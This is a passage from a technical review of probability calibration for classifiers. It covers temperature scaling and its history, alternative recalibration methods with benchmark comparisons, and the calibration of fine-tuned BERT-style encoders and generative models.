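The trend towards worse calibration also did not continue. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate, including Vision Transformers, were among the best calibrated. Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher calibration error, as Guo and colleagues had found, but the differences between families were too large for size to explain. The amount of pretraining data did not explain them either. For one ResNet-based model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 with 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pretraining images, respectively. Minderer and colleagues speculate that the differences between families come from architecture.

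In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three later image models were systematically underconfident on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The most striking was ConvNeXt, which had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, leaving ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated. Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which rules out the T ≥ 1 safeguard. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They mention architecture, the scale of pretraining, and training techniques such as regularisation and altering the training images, all of which changed at once.

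The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that bigger or newer classifiers are generally overconfident. Overfitting to NLL is a well-documented cause of overconfidence, and it is most likely to matter when training repeats the same examples many times, as fine-tuning often does. But the direction and size of the calibration error depend on the whole training setup, and the only reliable way to determine them is to measure them on held-out data.

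### From Cox to Guo

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 proposed a test of whether a set of yes/no forecasts was calibrated. The test multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a number β, fits β to the outcomes, and checks whether β differs from 1. In Cox's words, the probabilities "vary too much" if the fitted β is below 1 and "do not vary enough" if it is above 1. This β is 1/T, so in the first fit above it would be 0.46, which means the probabilities vary too much. Medical researchers still use versions of the test to check models that predict patients' outcomes.

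Cox used the number to diagnose forecasts. In 1999 John Platt used a similar formula to produce probabilities, for support vector machines, a type of classifier that outputs a score with no probabilistic meaning. Platt scaling passes the score z through the function

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

and fits the slope a and the intercept b to labelled data. Platt fitted them to the training set itself, and replaced the labels 0 and 1 with slightly softer values to limit the overfitting that this invites. With b = 0 and a = 1/T, the formula is temperature scaling for two labels.

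The name comes from physics, where a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$ (in suitable units). Treating the negative logit as an energy gives the softmax with a temperature. In machine learning, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized the parameter as a way to soften a large network's probabilities so that a smaller network could learn from them. In a widely read blog post the same year, Andrej Karpathy used it to control how varied a language model's text was. For this separate purpose, users set the temperature by hand.

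In 2017, Guo and colleagues extended the one-parameter version of Platt's method to any number of labels and tested it on modern networks. They wrote that they knew of no earlier use of temperature to calibrate a probabilistic model. This overlooks Cox, although he aimed to test forecasts rather than correct them. Temperature scaling has since become a standard option in Scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library.

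## Other ways to recalibrate a classifier

Temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every label and input. Most alternatives either correct each label separately or vary the correction by input. Like temperature scaling, they leave the trained model unchanged and use a calibration set to fit their parameters, but most have more parameters to fit.

| Method | What it fits | Parameters, 3 labels | Parameters, 100 labels | Can it change the label? |
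|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | one divisor, by minimising NLL | 1 | 1 | no |
| Expectation consistency | one divisor, by matching mean confidence to accuracy | 1 | 1 | no |
| Vector scaling | a multiplier and a constant per label | 6 | 200 | yes |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | a weight for every pair of labels, a constant per label | 12 | 10,100 | yes |
| Histogram binning, ten bins | a value per bin and label | 30 | 1,000 | yes |
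| Isotonic regression | a rising step function per label | depends on the data | depends on the data | yes |
| Input-dependent temperature | a small neural network | the network's weights | the network's weights | no |

### A correction for each label

On a two-label task, temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged at any T, because the logit margin is zero. That score is wrong if one label has become rarer since training. Suppose engineers train a complaint detector on equal numbers of complaints and other messages, but only 10% of the messages in use are complaints. If complaints and other messages each look the same as before, the true log-odds of a complaint are lower by log 9 ≈ 2.2 for every message, and a score of 0.5 should be 0.1. Platt scaling can make this correction because it has an intercept as well as a slope.

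Vector scaling does the same for any number of labels. It replaces each logit $z_k$ with $a_k z_k + b_k$, so it has 2K parameters for K labels. The battery review had logits of 2.0 for "negative", 0.5 for "neutral" and −1.0 for "positive". Adding 1 to the "neutral" logit, to correct a model that underrates that label, raises its probability from 0.18 to 0.37 and lowers that of "negative" from 0.79 to 0.60. Adding 2 would make "neutral" the most probable label, so vector scaling can change the classifier's answer as well as its confidence.

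Real networks make errors of this kind. In *Beyond temperature scaling*, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) fitted a temperature to a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then used a statistical test and found no clear miscalibration in the top-label confidence. But the probabilities were still systematically too high for one class and too low for another.

Matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the old ones, so evidence for one label can change the score of another. The calibrated probabilities are softmax(Wz + b), where z is the list of old logits, W is a K × K matrix of weights, b is a list of K constants, and K is the number of labels. In a classifier of house-number photographs, Kull and colleagues found a weight that raised the probability of class 2 whenever class 8 had a high probability. The classifier confused the two classes 26 fewer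 times after calibration.

Their own method, Dirichlet calibration, applies the same formula to log-probabilities instead of logits. They derive it by assuming that, among inputs with true label j, the model's lists of probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for lists that sum to one. Its density is proportional to

$$\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i^{(j)}-1}$$

so the log of the density is a weighted sum of the $\log p_i$ plus a constant. Bayes' rule then gives label probabilities of the form softmax(W log p + b).

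The method needs only probabilities, so it works with any classifier. Kull and colleagues tested it on 21 data sets with 11 kinds of classifier, most of which were not neural networks. Its average rank by NLL was 2.25 among seven options, including no calibration, compared with 4.61 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling's good reputation comes mainly from results on neural networks.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

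Histogram binning sorts the calibration examples into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of correct outcomes in its bin. It corrects the earlier example with two groups of ten predictions, which no single temperature could repair. The overconfident group goes from 0.95 to 0.80 and the underconfident group from 0.73 to 0.90. However, all inputs in a bin get the same score, so an operator can no longer tell the better ones from the worse. A bin with ten examples also gives a poor estimate.

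Isotonic regression chooses the bins from the data and requires that the corrected score never fall as the original score rises. The usual algorithm sorts the examples by score, merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency drops, and repeats until no drops remain. In the two-group example, the less confident group is right more often, so the algorithm merges the groups and gives all twenty predictions a score of 0.85. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it overfits more easily than Platt scaling.

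Isotonic regression is weak at the ends of the score range. If the lowest-scoring calibration examples all happen to be negative, it assigns that region a probability of 0, and one new positive example there makes the NLL infinite. In 2,184 two-label experiments on tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that isotonic regression lowered the average Brier score by 0.0025 but raised the average NLL by 0.09.

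*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compares calibration methods on a data set of telephone customers who may cancel their contracts. Isotonic regression worked best for four of the five classifiers. Temperature scaling failed on ensembles of decision trees trained with extra weight on the rarer class, because their scores formed two separate clusters.

With more than two labels, both methods usually treat each label as a yes/no question, fit a separate curve for it, and rescale the results to sum to one. The rescaling can undo some of the calibration, and the separate curves can change which label has the highest probability.

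### Other ways to set the temperature

Expectation consistency also uses a single T, but chooses it so that mean confidence equals accuracy. Mean confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so if the accuracy lies between those values, exactly one T works, and bisection can find it. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) justify this rule in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* by noting that an ideal Bayesian predictor, which knows the process that generates the data, has a mean confidence equal to its expected accuracy.

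In practice, the choice between minimising NLL and expectation consistency makes little difference. The two rules gave similar temperatures for eight image classifiers. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, minimising NLL gave T = 1.78 and expectation consistency gave 1.86, and the ECE fell from 0.079 to 0.030 and 0.025 respectively. Expectation consistency had an equal or lower ECE in all eight cases, but never by more than 0.005, and ECE favours it because it fits the top-label confidence that ECE tests. The Brier scores were almost the same. Clarté and colleagues found larger gains from expectation consistency on synthetic data, where the result depended heavily on the rule that generated the labels.

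Another option is to compute a separate temperature for each input. A single T above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including those that were already underconfident. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) compute per-input temperatures for image classifiers in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*. They train a second model to learn where each class tends to lie in a compressed version of the classifier's features. Misclassified images tend to lie far from the centre of their cluster, so a small network can use an image's position to compute its temperature.

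Joy and colleagues train this network to minimise NLL on held-out examples, with the classifier frozen. Training pushes T towards zero for examples the classifier gets right and raises it for those it gets wrong. Joy and colleagues report a lower ECE on three sets of photographs, including altered test images.

*Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) describes a simpler design, in which a neural network computes T from the logits alone. In the two-group example, the network could learn a separate temperature for each group. The paper reports calibration errors 30% lower on average than with ensemble temperature scaling, which averages the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution.

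### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues tested most of the simpler methods on 15 image classifiers and four text classifiers. They fitted each method to a validation set and measured ECE in 15 bins on a separate test set. These are seven of the 19 cases:

| Task | Labels | Calibration examples | Uncalibrated | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
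| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.022 | did not converge |
| 20 News, article topics | 20 | 2,259 | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.091 |
| Reuters, article topics | 8 | 1,097 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
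| Film reviews, two labels | 2 | 872 | 0.066 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 5 | 1,101 | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.024 |

Guo and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on images. In their results it had the lowest ECE for only 10 of the 15 image classifiers, though it was never far behind on the other five. On text, a binning method did slightly better in three of the four cases. The exception was Reuters, where the model was well calibrated to begin with and histogram binning doubled its ECE. Most of the differences on text are small enough to be chance. The test set for two-label film reviews, for instance, has only 1,821 examples. The text models were also older designs than BERT.

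Matrix scaling fails because it has too many parameters for the calibration set. With 100 labels, it has 10,100 parameters to fit on 5,000 examples. Each label has 101 parameters but only about 50 examples, so matrix scaling can fit accidental patterns and produce very high confidence scores from them. It did as well as temperature scaling with two labels, where it has six parameters, but was already worse than no calibration with 20 labels, where it has 420.

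The comparison also favours binning, because it ranks methods by an ECE that uses bins. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. In the 832 experiments with older tabular models and two labels, histogram binning with equal-sized groups reduced ECE the most, by 0.024 on average. It also had the worst Brier score of all 20 options, including no calibration, and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Berta and colleagues rank methods by Brier score because a correction can lower it only by improving calibration, and because it also penalises any loss of information.

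### Why only temperature scaling keeps every label

Vector and matrix scaling can both change the predicted label. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this is unavoidable for any linear method that is more flexible than temperature scaling. Suppose that, for every possible list of logits z, the top label of Wz + b is the same as the top label of z, including any ties. Then

$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^\top, \qquad b = \gamma \mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

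where I is the identity matrix and **1** is a list of ones. Written out, the new logit of label k is $\beta z_k + (\alpha^\top z + \gamma)$. The part in brackets is the same for every label, so the softmax ignores it, and what remains is temperature scaling with T = 1/β. The same holds for Dirichlet calibration.

The reason is that tied labels must stay tied. If all the logits are zero, all labels tie, and they still tie afterwards only if the constants in b are equal. If "negative" and "neutral" tie for first place, they must stay tied however far below them "positive" is, so the logit of "positive" cannot affect the margin between them. Their new margin must therefore be a multiple of the old one. The same is true of every pair of labels, and because the margins between three labels have to add up, the multiple, β, is the same for all pairs.

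Mattei and Loureiro use the theorem to argue for temperature scaling when a classifier is already very accurate, and also for non-linear methods. The theorem rules out only linear methods that keep the label for every conceivable input. A method that changes a few labels in practice may do no harm. In the *CalArena* experiments with older tabular models and more than two labels, a well-regularised form of matrix scaling changed accuracy by +0.16 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of 0.27. Histogram binning with equal-sized groups lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

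### Regularised and non-linear corrections

Guo and colleagues expected any method with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). Kull and colleagues disagreed, and used matrix scaling with a penalty on the constants and on the weights that link different labels. On 14 neural networks, this method had an average rank of 1.64 out of six by NLL, against 3.5 for temperature scaling. The gains were often small. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the NLL from 1.694 to 1.092, and regularised matrix scaling lowered it to 1.074.

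Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues proposed in November 2025, applies temperature scaling and then fits a penalised matrix to the output. The penalty grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as the calibration set grows. The method therefore stays close to temperature scaling when there is little data, but can use the matrix's extra weights when there is more.

In 1,365 experiments on tabular data with more than two labels, structured matrix scaling lowered the average NLL by 0.021, compared with 0.015 for temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without a penalty raised it by 0.064. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the unpenalised version raised the NLL by 35, while the structured version lowered it by 0.608 and temperature scaling lowered it by 0.602. The structured version's largest gain over temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 was for LeNet, where it lowered the NLL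 by 0.273, compared with 0.134.

Even a full matrix is too simple in some cases. Suppose positive examples have scores centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1, negative examples have scores centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. The true log-odds at score x are

$$-0.375x^2 + 1.25x + 0.318$$

At x = 1 the probability of a positive is 0.77, but at x = 5 it is 0.06, because such an extreme score is more likely to come from the widely spread negatives. A classifier that uses x as its logit gives a probability of 0.99 at x = 5, and temperature scaling cannot lower it below 0.5.

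Quadratic scaling adds a squared-logit term to Platt scaling, for a total of three parameters. In the 2,184 two-label experiments, it lowered the average NLL by 0.018, compared with 0.014 to 0.017 for two versions of temperature scaling. Its advantage appeared mainly with larger calibration sets. With 100 labels, the full quadratic version would need 1,010,100 parameters, and Berta and colleagues did not try it.

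### Choosing a method

With two labels, a correction with two or three parameters is a sensible default unless the calibration set is very small. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the logits, and beta calibration (a related three-parameter method) did best on average in *CalArena*. The gains were slight for older tabular models, where no method consistently beat the original scores.

The size of the calibration set matters more when there are more labels. Unpenalised matrix scaling is risky unless there are many examples per parameter. In Berta and colleagues' main benchmark comparisons with more than two labels, structured matrix scaling ranked first on average, while ordinary matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration barely improved on temperature scaling. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, a full matrix needs about a million parameters and was too slow to fit, and ensemble temperature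 scaling ranked first. The benchmark did not include language models, so these rankings are only a starting point for text.

If the predicted labels must stay fixed, for example because someone has already approved the classifier's accuracy, an operator can use a single temperature, ensemble temperature scaling or an input-dependent temperature. The operator can also keep the original label and calculate its probability with a more flexible method, but that method may give another label a higher probability than the one the system reports.

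## Calibration of fine-tuned encoders

Most of the evidence on recalibration so far comes from image classifiers and tabular data. A BERT-style classifier differs in that its encoder is pre-trained on a huge amount of unlabelled text before a short period of training on the labelled task. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, were the first to measure in detail how this affects the classifier's probabilities. They found good calibration on data like the training data and much worse calibration on other data. Later studies have confirmed their measurements, but not that this pattern holds in general.

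### From masked words to labels

Engineers pretrain an encoder by hiding some of the tokens in a text, typically 15%, and training it to restore them. For "The battery ___ after two days", a final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, perhaps 0.6 for "died" and 0.1 for "failed". The loss is the NLL of the hidden tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

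where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the visible rest of the text.

For classification, a new layer with random initial weights replaces this final layer and receives the encoder's summary of the text (768 numbers in the base version of BERT). Fine-tuning then adjusts the new layer and the whole encoder together to minimise the NLL of the correct labels, usually called cross-entropy in this setting.

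Fine-tuning replaces the layer that predicts missing words with one that predicts labels, so good calibration on the first task doesn't guarantee it on the second. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) reports the calibration of masked-word probabilities from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining. With 15% of tokens hidden, the ECE was between 0.027 and 0.075 on seven collections of text. With half the tokens hidden, it rose only to between 0.043 and 0.101.

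They argue that fine-tuning destroys this property because the encoder loses features that it learned in pretraining. Their comparison on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, doesn't show that, since the fine-tuned classifier had a lower ECE (0.022) than the masked-word predictions (0.030). Their better evidence comes from unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect questions with the same meaning, then gave it encyclopaedia passages, for which neither label makes sense. Its average confidence was higher on these passages than on real question pairs throughout training, and approached 100% after three passes through the training data.

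### The 2020 measurements

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, for at most three passes through the data, and averaged the results of five runs. Each task had an in-domain test set, from the same source as the training data, and a shifted one from a different source:

- In natural language inference, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The training data were SNLI, which comes from image captions, and the shifted set was MNLI, which covers ten kinds of written and spoken English.
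- In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two texts mean the same. The training data were question pairs from the website Quora (QQP), and the shifted set was pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- In commonsense reasoning, it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. The training data were SWAG, and the shifted set was HellaSWAG, whose examples exploit the statistical biases of pretrained models.

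They fitted T on held-out data from the training source and used it for both test sets. They also worked out which T would have suited each shifted set. In this table, the shifted sets are in italics:

| Test set | BERT, ECE | BERT, ECE with in-domain T | BERT, best T | RoBERTa, ECE | RoBERTa, ECE with in-domain T | RoBERTa, best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.025 | 0.011 | 1.20 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 1.16 |
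| *MNLI* | 0.070 | 0.036 | 1.41 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 1.25 |
| QQP | 0.027 | 0.010 | 1.34 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 1.39 |
| *TwitterPPDB* | 0.085 | 0.072 | 2.91 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 2.79 |
| SWAG | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 1.10 |
| *HellaSWAG* | 0.126 | 0.128 | 3.61 | 0.119 | 0.112 | 2.77 |

The in-domain calibration errors are small even before scaling, and almost no measurable error remains afterward. SNLI's test set has 4,923 pairs, so if most confidences are above 0.9, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of very roughly 0.007 by chance.

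The scaled figures are less reliable than they look. Desai and Durrett chose T by trying values from 0.01 to 5 and comparing calibration errors, instead of minimising NLL, so they tuned T on the same measure they report. Also, BERT's T of 0.99 on SWAG changes a four-way confidence by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to explain the fall in ECE from 0.025 to 0.009. The published T may be an average over runs with values above and below 1, but Desai and Durrett don't say.

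Temperature scaling with the in-domain T did not help on HellaSWAG. BERT's accuracy fell from 79% on SWAG to 34% on HellaSWAG, where guessing would give 25%, but its confidence fell much less. The in-domain T was close to 1 because the model needed little correction on SWAG. Finding the T that suited HellaSWAG, 3.61, requires labelled HellaSWAG examples. On MNLI, where the shift was milder, the in-domain T more than halved RoBERTa's calibration error.

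Desai and Durrett also tested two older, much smaller models without this kind of pretraining. The simpler one, with 382,000 parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, had an ECE of 0.010 on SNLI, lower than either encoder before scaling. But it was less accurate, and its ECE on HellaSWAG was 0.404. These results support pretraining more for its accuracy and its calibration on shifted data than for its in-domain calibration.

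### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the targets during fine-tuning. For a three-label example whose first label is correct, the usual target is (1, 0, 0), and training can always lower the loss by widening the logit margin. With a smoothing parameter α of 0.1, the target becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.9, and widening the margin beyond that point raises it.

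This introduces an error of its own. Suppose a label is correct for a fraction q of inputs of some kind. Its average target is

$$0.9q + 0.05(1-q) = 0.05 + 0.85q$$

and because NLL is a proper scoring rule, an ideal model outputs this number instead of q. It gives a confidence of 0.88 where it should give 0.98, and 0.65 where it should give 0.70. At RoBERTa's SNLI accuracy of 0.91, the mean confidence would be 0.83. Smoothing should therefore leave a model underconfident in-domain, unless overfitting happens to cancel the effect.

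| RoBERTa, before temperature scaling | SNLI | QQP | SWAG | *MNLI* | *TwitterPPDB* | *HellaSWAG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ordinary targets | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.119 |
| ECE, smoothed targets | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.021 |

In-domain, smoothing increased the error roughly threefold or more. On HellaSWAG it cut the error from 0.119 to 0.021, because the model was right only 42% of the time and almost anything that lowered its confidence would have helped. Desai and Durrett conclude that smoothing is generally more effective on shifted data, but for RoBERTa that conclusion depends heavily on the HellaSWAG result. On MNLI, smoothing made calibration worse, and ordinary training with the in-domain T gave a much lower error of 0.015.

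The paper does not explain why temperature scaling raised the in-domain ECE of every smoothed model, for example from 0.064 to 0.087 for RoBERTa on SNLI. The search for the temperature with the lowest calibration error included T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it should not have increased the error.

### Longer fine-tuning and confident mistakes

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) tracked accuracy and confidence during the training of RoBERTa and the encoder-decoder model T5. Early in training, both rose, and ECE went up or down depending on which rose faster. Later, accuracy leveled off while confidence kept rising, so ECE grew. Adding trainable parameters had a similar effect once the model could do the task well.

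Researchers added a phrase such as "It was ___" to each review and fine-tuned models to fill the gap with "good" or "bad". This method keeps the masked-word layer from pretraining instead of adding a new, randomly initialised classification layer. The models still became overconfident, so random initialisation of that layer can't be the whole cause.

Their in-domain calibration errors are much larger than those from 2020. RoBERTa was 85.9% accurate on MNLI but had a mean confidence of 96.2%, with an ECE of 0.095. On three other tasks, the ECE was between 0.073 and 0.171. Temperature scaling reduced all four ECEs to between 0.009 and 0.029. The two studies differ in data and fine-tuning method as well as training length, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to longer training.

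Chen and colleagues suspect that the low in-domain error in the 2020 study came from high accuracy combined with uniformly high confidence. A low ECE can hide overconfidence in this way, since a model that is right 91% of the time and always certain has an ECE of only 0.09. But this doesn't fit the study's figures. RoBERTa was right on 82% of SWAG examples, so constant certainty would have produced an ECE of 0.18, and the measured value was 0.018.

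They also report the mean confidence on wrong answers, which was 87% for RoBERTa on MNLI. A calibrated model can also be confident in its mistakes. If it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.86 and is right 86% of the time, its mean confidence on wrong answers is 0.86. Mean confidence on wrong answers does reflect how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues write that temperature scaling and label smoothing lower confidence on right and wrong answers by almost the same amount. Their MNLI figures for RoBERTa support this for label smoothing, which lowers confidence by 10 points on right answers and 8 on wrong ones, but not for temperature scaling, which lowers it by 9 and 16 points.

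As an alternative, Chen and colleagues trained a separate T5 model to predict whether RoBERTa's answer was right. On MNLI, mean confidence in wrong answers fell to 34%, but the ECE rose to 0.185 because confidence in right answers fell too. A likely reason is that they trained the T5 model on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In use, 86% of answers were right, so the model's log-odds should have been about 1.8 higher. Platt scaling could make this correction because it includes an intercept.

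A model can also be fine-tuned for longer without drifting so far from its pretrained state. He and colleagues tested several gentler methods on the 2020 tasks. The most successful on TwitterPPDB continued the masked-word training alongside the new task, using general text with the original model's probabilities as targets. It lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 0.101 to 0.013 with no loss of accuracy. Other results were mixed. LoRA, which freezes the encoder and trains a small set of added weights, improved calibration on SNLI but raised the ECE on SWAG from 0.014 to 0.051 and lowered accuracy by four points. They did not apply temperature scaling, which might have matched the in-domain gains with much less computation.

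### Model size and the choice of encoder

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, fine-tuned a family of BERT models that differ only in their number of layers and the width of each layer. They added ALBERT, which has as many layers as BERT-base but shares weights between them and so needs only 12 million parameters. These are the results for models trained on SNLI:

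| Layers / width | SNLI, ECE | SNLI, scaled | *MNLI*, ECE | *MNLI*, in-domain T | *MNLI*, smoothed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 128 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.037 |
| 4 / 256 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.156 | 0.129 | 0.062 |
| 4 / 512 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.146 | 0.112 | 0.068 |
| 8 / 512 | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 12 / 768 (BERT-base) | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.041 | 0.050 |
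| ALBERT | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.042 |

Model size made little difference to in-domain calibration. The smallest model, with 4 million parameters, was as well calibrated as BERT-base, though less accurate. On the shifted set, MNLI, it was far worse calibrated. BERT-base was probably more confident there, but it was right 70% of the time and the small model only 48%, so BERT-base's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Label smoothing helped the small model most and raised its MNLI accuracy to 57%.

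The good in-domain result did not hold on every task. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels, BERT-base had an ECE of 0.081 at an accuracy of 91%, so it was nearly certain of almost all its predictions. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.045, and part of the remaining error is noise because the test set has only 911 sentences.

The broadest comparison is by Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned base and large versions of five encoders, with six runs each, on sentiment, natural language inference and commonsense tasks. The large versions were slightly worse calibrated in-domain, except on commonsense reasoning, where they were clearly better. On shifted data, the large versions had lower ECE. This agrees with Dan and Roth's results for smaller models.

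ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE overall. It is pretrained to detect which words in a text a small generator has replaced, rather than to fill gaps. Original BERT had the highest in-domain ECE of the five and the smallest pretraining corpus, at 16 gigabytes compared with 85 to 161 for the others. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more text may improve calibration. But the encoders also differ in design and pretraining task, so the comparison can't isolate any one cause.

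They also compared temperature scaling with three methods that need more computation: averaging five separately fine-tuned models, averaging ten passes with parts of the network randomly switched off, and making the last layer Bayesian. Temperature scaling reduced ECE the most, and the Bayesian layer increased it. The ensemble helped less than they expected from earlier work on other networks, possibly because all five models start from the same pretrained weights and so make similar mistakes.

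For fine-tuning, they recommend focal loss, which multiplies each example's loss by a factor that shrinks as the model gets the example right:

$$-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

Here p is the model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.01, so training gains very little by widening its margin. Like label smoothing, focal loss biases predictions toward underconfidence. If a label is correct 90% of the time on a two-way choice, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.69, so it is not a proper scoring rule. It improves calibration when overfitting causes overconfidence of about the same size. Xiao and colleagues tested the losses only on BERT-base, where focal loss had a competitively low ECE on all three tasks, both in-domain and shifted.

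### ModernBERT and recent measurements

Later papers cite Desai and Durrett for opposite conclusions. Xiao and colleagues cite them as evidence that pretrained models are well calibrated. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) lists them among studies that found BERT-style models poorly calibrated. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues) also describes overconfidence as a common finding.

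He and colleagues reran the RoBERTa experiments and got in-domain ECEs of 0.022, 0.024 and 0.014, similar to the 0.019, 0.023 and 0.018 reported in 2020. But fine-tuned encoders are not always well calibrated in-domain. On other tasks and with other training setups, the error before scaling has been several times larger. Temperature scaling usually removes most of this error, so it is safer to assume that an encoder needs scaling until a held-out test shows otherwise.

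There is little evidence yet on the calibration of newer encoders. ModernBERT, released in 2024, can process 8,192 tokens at once, while BERT has to truncate long documents. Henning and colleagues tried both on hospital notes, where the task is to assign every applicable medical code from a set of 8,930. They also tried BiomedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, and it was the best encoder in their development tests even though it also has to truncate the notes. This result doesn't show whether ModernBERT is better calibrated than BERT.

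Calibration errors on such a task can't be compared with the ECEs from 2020. Each code gets its own yes/no probability, and most codes don't apply to most notes. As with class-wise ECE, the many probabilities near zero would make almost any classifier look well calibrated. Henning and colleagues therefore bin probabilities above and below 0.5 separately and weight all bins equally. A small group of badly calibrated "yes" predictions then counts as much as thousands of easy "no" predictions. Many rare codes still have errors near zero, because they are easy to predict or the classifier never predicts them.

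They also tested ways of fine-tuning BERT on news articles with 103 possible topics. Focal loss lowered the calibration error from 0.078 to 0.054 and slightly improved the predictions. Giving all positive examples extra weight, based on the topic's frequency, raised the error to 0.148. This is expected because the weighting makes topics look more common in training than they are.

*Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (2026) reports a fitted temperature of 2.15 for ModernBERT-large in a detector of AI-written text, well above the 1.0 to 1.4 that BERT and RoBERTa needed in-domain. But the team trained the detector with a loss that rewards ranking AI-written texts above human ones, not with cross-entropy. A ranking doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so this training doesn't tie the scores to frequencies. The high temperature may therefore be due more to the loss than to ModernBERT.

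## How a confidence score is read from a generative model

A fine-tuned encoder gives each label one probability, but a GPT-style model gives probabilities to tokens, so its confidence in a label depends on which tokens count as the answer. For the battery review, the confidence was 0.52, 0.80 or a little above 0.52, depending on that choice. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of confidence before measuring a generative model's calibration, and a different definition can change which of two models looks better calibrated.

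### Why there is no single probability of the answer

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible string of tokens, and many strings can express the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) uses the question of which North American country has the most people. "USA", "United States" and "United States of America" are all correct, so they split the probability of a correct answer. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "USA". If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "Canada", because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the name.

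*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition by adding up the probability that goes to synonyms of the permitted answers:

$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell}\big(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\big)$$

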